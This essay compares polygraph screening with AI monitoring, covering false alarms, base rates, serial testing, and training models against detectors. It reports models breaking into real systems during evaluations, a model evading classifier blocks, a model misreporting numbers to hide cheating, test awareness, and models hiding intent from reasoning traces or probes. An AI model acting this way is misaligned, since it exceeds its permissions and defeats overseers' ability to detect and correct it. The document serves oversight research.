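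The CIA once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases", according to the Webster commission's report, which the National Research Council quotes. An unresolved case amounted to suspension for the officer involved, sometimes for years, and the effect on morale was "devastating". A commission on the Department of Energy's laboratories, led by John Hamre, also reported "severe morale problems" and recommended screening only people with access to the most sensitive secrets.

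Rejecting a job applicant by mistake usually costs less, because the agency hasn't trained them yet, but it can still do considerable harm. The Los Angeles Times (2017) described David Kirk, a career Marine pilot with a top-secret clearance who had flown in the helicopters that carried President Bush and two vice presidents. He applied for a pilot's job with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and failed its polygraph test after two sessions totaling eight hours.

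At the time, 65% of CBP's applicants were failing the polygraph, compared with 36% at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and under 35% at both the FBI and the Secret Service. These rates come from Fox News, which cited figures the Associated Press published in 2017. The agencies didn't give Fox News any newer figures.

The false positive rate can't be calculated from the failure rate, because nobody independently established which applicants were lying. Some applicants had broken the hiring rules. CBP later cut the disqualification period for marijuana use from two years to 90 days, and its pass rate rose from 25% to 40%, according to FEDmanager's *CBP Still Not Meeting Hiring Goals Despite Changes*. Congressional auditors at GAO also found that pass rates generally improved after CBP changed its rules.

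The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined complaints about the tests and reported its conclusion in *Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (DHS OIG, 2018). But an ambiguous complaint doesn't show that the test was right, because an applicant who truthfully denies a secret crime usually can't prove their innocence.

### Why agencies stop failing people

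The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to fail fewer people. Managers have a reason to do this, because they can see when a loyal employee's career has stalled but can't tell a spy who passes from everyone else who passed. The National Research Council had only anecdotal evidence that agencies reduce false alarms this way when testing their own staff.

Its committee calculated what share of spies such programmes would catch at three levels of the accuracy index (A), assuming that nobody used countermeasures.

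| Programme | People flagged | Spies caught if A = 0.90 | If A = 0.80 | If A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense counterintelligence tests | 3% | 48% | 25% | 14% |
| FBI staff tests after Robert Hanssen's arrest | about 1% | 30% | 13% | 7% |

The committee considered an A of 0.90 too optimistic for real screening, so both programmes would probably miss well over half the spies they tested. Even a spy who failed the test might go undetected. The National Research Council understood that at the Department of Energy, further investigation almost always cleared people who failed, unless they had admitted something.

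Agencies can also keep a strict test and ignore its results. Under a 2019 policy, the DEA disqualifies applicants for three years if they fail. But Government Executive (2023) reported that the agency had hired 66 special agents and 11 intelligence analysts whose tests had indicated deception. The Justice Department's inspector general said this created security risks and made hiring look unfair. The FBI seems to have been stricter with applicants. In 2018, the same inspector general's office (DOJ OIG) reviewed 12 applicants with unresolved polygraph results and found that the FBI had followed its policy of not offering them jobs.

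A lenient programme may still deter some spies and prompt some confessions. The National Research Council accepted this as a possible reason to keep such a programme, but warned that deterrence would weaken if people learned that almost nobody failed. It was more worried that officials would treat a pass as proof of loyalty. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the test flags 3% of staff. Even with an A of 0.90, a pass would only lower the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900. An agency that relaxed its other precautions as a result could end up less secure than without the test.

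### Do false alarms fall evenly?

Research in social psychology suggests that people who face prejudice may react differently in a tense interview, whether or not they are lying. If so, the polygraph could wrongly flag some groups more often than others, and an average can hide the difference. Suppose a test wrongly flags 15% of 320 truthful people in one group and 30% of 81 truthful people in another. The overall false positive rate is 18%, even though truthful people in the smaller group are twice as likely to be flagged.

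The group sizes in this example come from a real dataset, but the error rates are invented because the real ones are unavailable. The National Research Council described 1,141 examinations from training classes at the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. False positives were significantly more common among the 81 truthful African American examinees than among the 320 truthful white examinees. Its committee knew of this result only from a brief mention in another study and could find no report on the data. So nobody can check how the trainees conducted the tests, how large the difference was, or whether something else explains it.

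Reed's 1993 study, which mentioned the dataset, covered 375 other tests given by trainees and found no reliable difference in accuracy between African American and white examinees. The only other study of race that the committee found had 40 polygraph records. The committee's main criticism was that researchers had done little research on the question, and this evidence is too limited to show whether the polygraph is biased.

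False alarms about AI models can also be concentrated in particular kinds of work. Anthropic used transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations to test classifiers designed to block cyberattacks. All the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. People who use AI for legitimate security work are likely to encounter more false alarms than people who use it to edit essays.

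### Ten minutes per flag

In the earlier example of a million reasoning traces, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate produced about 10,080 flags, 80 of them correct. If a person spends 10 minutes on each flag, the review takes 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, which is 21 hours for each concealing trace found. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would produce about 1,080 flags, and reviewing them would take 180 hours, or a little over two hours for each concealing trace found.

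Ten minutes per review is an assumption, and often too low. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The model actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run, and a reviewer could easily spend a day on one such transcript.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. At the 1% rate, a reviewer who read 48 flags a day would find a real case about every two and a half days, and one who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

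Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure. The company's models practise on simulated tasks called training environments, and automated monitors flag faulty ones, such as those that are impossible or reward cheating. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms had made the reviewers careless, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month while it overhauled the system, and it flagged more than 10% of them in that time.

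### Stopping honest work

If a monitor can stop an agent automatically, a false alarm interrupts someone's work before any reviewer sees the alarm. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Even a low false-alarm rate can stop many long tasks. Suppose a live monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of honest actions, its errors are independent, and one flag ends the task. An honest agent on a 1,000-action task then has a 63% chance of being stopped. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 10%.

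A developer can make each false alarm less disruptive by limiting how the monitor responds. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a classifier blocks individual actions but lets the agent continue. After three blocks in a row, the tool prompts the user for a decision. Blocking single actions wastes less honest work, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances. When Anthropic replayed part of an attack by its Mythos 5 model with this classifier running, the model often tried to get around the blocks, though only in fairly simple ways.

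False alarms can also lead developers to leave a detector off. Anthropic doesn't use its cyberattack classifiers or its auto-mode classifier in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much, and an evaluation of hacking skills can't work if a classifier stops every attempt to hack. When Anthropic tested the classifiers on three of the incidents, it found that the cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three and the auto-mode classifier two. Like a lenient polygraph threshold, leaving the classifiers off avoided false alarms but also gave up protection.

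### How much do developers flag?

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents in September 2026. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken people more than 1.5 million hours at 10 minutes each. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

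This search doesn't provide a false positive rate for concealment. The initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are often innocent. Anthropic also says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents.

Anthropic's routine monitoring sends far fewer cases to people. According to a summary of the company's August 2026 risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), automated monitors check all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 5% or 25% of others. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. At 10 minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about a day. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

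The rates for particular kinds of misconduct are lower still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety assessment of its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million (0.0002%) of the model's outputs. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of internal coding sessions also imply a very low rate.

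A very low failure rate on the polygraph shows that the test is missing most cases, but a low flag rate doesn't show the same of a monitor, which may be much more accurate. A monitor that flagged two outputs in a million might have caught every clearly dishonest one if there were only two, but at most 2% of them if there were 100. None of these published counts includes the share of honest traces that the monitor wrongly flagged or the share of concealing traces that it missed.

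### Who bears the harm?

In the National Research Council's example, the polygraph wrongly flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The trace monitor with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 125 honest traces for every concealing one it catches. These false positive indexes are similar, but the polygraph's false alarms are more burdensome. Clearing 200 employees requires 200 security investigations, and each employee may spend months under suspicion, while clearing 125 traces takes about 21 hours of reading.

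A person who wrongly fails a polygraph test bears much of the harm, and an apology may not restore their career. When a monitor wrongly flags a model, the error mainly affects the user whose task stops and the person who reviews the flag. False alarms also make staff trust the monitor less, and staff who no longer trust it may ignore a correct warning.

Automated review can reduce the cost further. A polygraph test at CBP cost about $2,200 in 2017, not including any investigation of the people who failed, according to The Washington Times (2017). A second AI model can reread millions of flagged traces without new interviews. The National Research Council noted that a threshold that flags people fairly readily makes sense when false positives do relatively little harm. A false positive index too high for screening employees may therefore be tolerable for monitoring AI models.

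This only works if the automated reviewer doesn't discard the correct flags along with the false ones. Anthropic found one case in which its monitoring would probably have failed. In the most serious incident, its monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated.

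Some monitors also judge people. In 2026, Anthropic had a model check what people had typed while the company's safeguards against biological weapons were off for some contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the check flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. An employee wrongly flagged could come under suspicion at work, like one who wrongly fails a polygraph test.

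## What can an imperfect detector be used for?

Agencies and AI developers use detector results to clear subjects, choose cases for investigation and discourage misconduct. Developers can also use them to train models, a use that has no equivalent in polygraph testing. The same error rates may be tolerable for one purpose and dangerous for another.

### What a pass is worth

In the National Research Council's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, 8,394 people pass at the suspicious threshold, and two of them are spies. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. At the friendly threshold, eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, so the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,250.

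In both cases, an official could truthfully report that more than 99.9% of the people who passed were loyal. But 99.9% of the employees were loyal before the test, so the figure is high almost entirely because spies are rare. The National Research Council's committee talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies and found a widespread belief that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion.

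The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. The US Senate's intelligence committee described the case in a 1994 report, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*. Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and took the tests in 1986 and 1991. In the first, he reacted slightly when asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He offered an innocent explanation, which the examiner readily accepted. The CIA's inspector general later criticised the examiner for being too friendly. By 1991, a colleague had reported that Ames was living far beyond his salary, but the examiners were poorly briefed on this. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

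If the two results had been independent, passing twice at the suspicious threshold would have lowered the chance that Ames was a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 17,600. But a person who can stay calm through one test can probably do so again five years later, so the second pass was much weaker evidence than an independent result would have been.

For any detector, the chance that a subject who passes is deceptive depends on the sensitivity s, the false positive rate f and the base rate b:

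P(deceptive | pass) = (1 − s) × b / [(1 − s) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b)]

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is concealing something. The developer's test wrongly flags 16% of honest models, and the new model passes. If the test catches 80% of concealing models, the chance of concealment falls to 2.6%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still 9.6%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

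The developer sees the same clean result either way. It can measure the test's sensitivity on model organisms, but a model that can keep its plans out of its reasoning trace might be much harder to catch. The 2.6% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the test would catch the new model about as often as it caught the model organisms.

This assumption is less safe when models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine transcripts from its automated audits. A judge model rated the internal evidence as connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those from Opus 5.5. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour,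 so outsiders can't tell how much a clean audit should count in a model's favour.

### Safety arguments that rely on clean traces

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence of this kind in a much longer argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. (A misaligned model acts or reasons in ways its developers would reject if they fully understood them.) The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

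In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines how these claims depend on one another. The evidence for the first is that models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their traces and at disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. One of them, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a model would have to think so much about causing a catastrophe that Anthropic would catch it at least once. He doubts this, partly because Anthropic didn't notice its models breaking into real computer systems until OpenAI's breach prompted it to search old transcripts.

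Safeguards that depend on the same evidence can fail together. Suppose an audit and later monitoring each have a 5% chance of missing a concealing model. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. But if both rely on reasoning traces, and there is a 4% chance that the model can keep its plans out of them, the chance that both miss it is at least 4%, or 16 times as high.

In October, METR published an outside assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident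 that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while it was reviewing their work. Their reason for accepting a low risk will weaken as models become more capable. If a model is harmless because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor could be dangerous even if its traces look just as clean.

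Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it only picks up something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The "strong hope" is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

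There are arguments for monitoring a model's behaviour and for monitoring its beliefs. Developers mainly want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and a model might have a bad goal without being aware of it. But a sophisticated plan carried out over many separate conversations may require the model to know its goal. Evidence about its beliefs could then be more informative than a few samples of its behaviour, because a single dangerous action may look like a mistake.

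The arithmetic of reaching 95% is simple. In the example above, the developer was 90% confident that the model was honest, and a pass at 80% sensitivity raised this to 97.4%. It is harder to show that the sensitivity is 80% for a model that nobody built as a test case. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is "well out of reach" for current methods but that the weak one remains plausible. A clean trace is therefore some evidence of honesty, but the rest of a safety argument should still hold if the monitor has missed something.

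### Flags as a reason to look further

The National Research Council thought that if agencies screened employees at all, they should use a failed polygraph test only to trigger a detailed investigation, not as a basis for action against the employee. The Department of Energy's rules already barred it from punishing anyone solely because of a polygraph result. But the council's committee could not find a written standard at the department or any other agency for combining the result with other information. When the committee repeatedly asked to see the department's manual on the subject, officials first said it was for official use only, and later that they were still preparing it.

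Doctors often use an imperfect test as a first step. A mammogram flags many women who don't have cancer, and a biopsy then shows which of the flagged women do. The National Research Council calls this serial testing, in which only people who test positive take the next test. It works best when the second test is more accurate, even if it costs more or is more invasive. The council's committee knew of no more accurate test that could follow the polygraph in security screening, so a failed polygraph led straight to a full investigation.

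In the earlier example, 100 of a million reasoning traces conceal something. The first monitor correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 honest ones. Suppose a second test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate checks every flagged trace. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms the flags on 72 of the concealing traces and about 100 of the honest ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 0.8% to 42%, but the second test misses eight concealing traces that the first monitor caught.

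Parallel testing, which flags a trace if either test flags it, has the opposite effect. Together, the two tests would catch 98 of the 100 concealing traces but wrongly flag about 19,900 honest ones.

The benefit of serial testing depends heavily on whether the two tests make independent errors. Some honest traces, such as those from work on fraud cases, may trigger false alarms in both tests for the same reason. The table shows the results if the second test repeats some of the first test's false alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

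| False alarms with a shared cause | Concealing traces still flagged | Honest traces still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 10% | 72 | 1,090 | 6% |
| 50% | 72 | 5,050 | 1.4% |
| All | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

In the last row, the second test makes the results slightly worse because it discards eight correct flags and no incorrect ones. Running the same model again on the same transcript with slightly different instructions could have nearly the same effect. The National Research Council similarly warned that polygraph examiners who see a colleague's verdict before scoring a chart will probably agree more often, but the final decision is likely to be less accurate.

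AI developers have better ways to get independent evidence than polygraph examiners do. They can rerun a flagged model many times from the same point, which investigators can't do with a suspected spy. If the model falsifies results in 5% of these runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 independent runs will show it. But the model may detect that the reruns are tests and behave differently, so failing to reproduce the misconduct doesn't clear the model.

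A second option is to compare the model's account with records it didn't write. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reviewing test runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice at first assumed that the grader was making mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid a material difference in how its solutions worked. A reviewer who relied on the explanations would have dismissed correct flags as false alarms. This kind of check can only test claims about what a model did, not why it did it.

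A developer can also examine the model's internal activity. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report on UK AISI's interviews with 25 experts, says that developers have started to use simple probes in some products. More advanced methods are still too immature for broad use where safety depends on them. The best probe in Cooney and colleagues' study had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies. If an independent second test correctly classified 65% of the correct flags and 65% of the false ones, it would keep 52 of the 80 correct flags and about 3,500 of the 9,999 false ones. That would save reviewers time, but only 1.5% of the remaining flags would be correct.

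A second test that examines only the cases selected by the first can't recover those the first one missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent had missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which no review of the original 141,000 could have found.

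### Does the threat of detection work on models?

A lie detector can produce confessions even if it doesn't work. In 1971, the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a method they called the "bogus pipeline". Researchers connect a person to an impressive but fake machine and convince them it can read their true attitudes. People who believe in the machine tend to be more willing to admit views they would otherwise hide.

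The National Research Council found no evidence that real polygraphs draw out admissions more readily than inert machines that people believe are polygraphs. Security officials at several agencies said the polygraph revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the charts can identify liars, because frightened applicants might make the same admissions when connected to a convincing fake. The council's committee also found surprisingly little research on deterrence.

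The closest evidence for AI models concerns deterrence. peralice gave two versions of Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Starting a run with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only one task.

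It is hard to say whether this counts as deterrence. Fable 5.2 may have avoided cheating because it expected to be caught, or because the line made clear that the testers didn't want cheating. Either way, the result is useful only if the model also behaves well in ordinary work, and its behavior after a warning reveals little about its behavior without one. A developer could put a similar warning in every prompt, but the model might learn to ignore it if nothing ever happened when it cheated.

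A warning may also make a model harder to monitor, as when GPT-6 Astra wrote less in its trace after OpenAI told it about a monitor. People who believe in the bogus pipeline think hiding is useless, but a model that knows a monitor is reading its trace may still be able to evade the monitor.

None of these experiments tested whether a model confesses when it believes a fake detector works. To test this properly, researchers would need to tell models with known secrets that a machine could read their thoughts, then count how many confessed. They would also need to include honest models, because false confessions could outnumber true ones. Suppose that 10% of models are concealing something, that 80% of those confess, and that 18% of honest models also confess, which is about Llama 3.3 70B's false confession rate. Only about a third of the confessions would then be true.

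Developers can also train models to confess. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-5 write a separate report after each answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted there, including cheating, could reduce the reward for its original answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

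A polygraph examiner tries to make the suspect afraid of being caught in a lie, while OpenAI's method tries to remove the reason for lying. This may work better for models, but the results come from conditions similar to those in training. A model with a serious hidden aim might admit to small faults, which the training rewards, and keep quiet about the aim.

Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought training models to be more forthcoming could become central to oversight as reasoning traces become less informative. But they disagreed about whether the effects of this training would carry over to real use. Taylor and colleagues describe most of these methods as early-stage.

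### Training a model against its detector

A developer whose monitor catches a model cheating could penalise the model for it. Suppose that cheating earns the model an extra reward g, and the developer subtracts a penalty c every time the monitor flags it. If the monitor catches a particular kind of cheating with probability s and flags honest work with probability f, honesty earns more on average only if

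c × (s − f) > g

Suppose the gain from cheating (g) is 1, the penalty for being flagged (c) is 2, and the false alarm rate (f) is 1%. Honesty then earns a higher average reward than cheating if the monitor catches more than 51% of cheating. If the monitor catches 95% of open cheating, a model that cheats openly will lose on average. But if the model finds a way to cheat that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, it will gain an average of 0.8, while an honest model will lose an average of 0.02 to false alarms. Training will then favour concealment. A large enough penalty can fix this, but only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than it flags honest work (s > f).

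Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning trace. A small amount of this training made the model behave better. With more, it stopped writing about its intention to cheat but kept cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor could no longer catch it. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting this kind of pressure on traces, even if their models behave somewhat worse as a result.

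Training against a detector can also make a model honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied when this happens. In preference learning, reviewers compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector that read the model's internal activity to select answers for careful review. Careful reviewers recognised the lies and marked them down, while other reviewers believed the lies and preferred them. A model could therefore earn a high reward by telling lies that the detector missed.

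The outcome depended partly on how freely the model could explore. When it trained on new answers it generated, it sometimes learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector was sensitive enough, or if the training strongly penalised it for moving away from its original behaviour. When it trained on a fixed set of answers instead, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivity. A model that sees only existing answers has less opportunity to discover new ways to evade the detector.

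These results fit the inequality above. A sensitive detector removes the incentive to lie, and limits on exploration make the model less likely to find lies the detector misses. But a developer would need to know how sensitive the detector is to lies the model hasn't yet learned to tell, and testing it on the original model's lies doesn't measure that.

A later study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), trained models on programming tasks where cheating arose naturally, using a probe of the model's internal activity as the detector. Some models learned to write justifications for their cheating that kept the probe from flagging it. In others, training changed the internal activity so that the probe no longer worked, which could happen even without a penalty for triggering it. Strong enough penalties, combined with strong limits on how far the model could change, produced honest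 models.

Reasoning traces may become less informative even if a developer never grades them. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) penalised models only for their final answers, and the traces still became less revealing. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make an acceptable answer more likely, so training reinforces both. This is one reason to be cautious about relying on a developer's assurance that it never graded its model's traces.

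Some developers have graded their models' reasoning traces. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", in his words. He also warns of a less direct effect, in which a company that knows how it will measure its models is likely to manage them towards good scores. For example, staff might try several training methods and keep the one whose model has the cleanest audit, even if they never use a monitor's verdict as a reward.

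A developer that trains a model against a monitor can no longer treat a pass from that monitor as independent evidence of honesty. It would need another detector that played no part in training or in choosing between models, and preferably one that uses different evidence. Even this may not be enough, because a model that has learned to hide its cheating from one monitor of its trace may also have hidden it from others.
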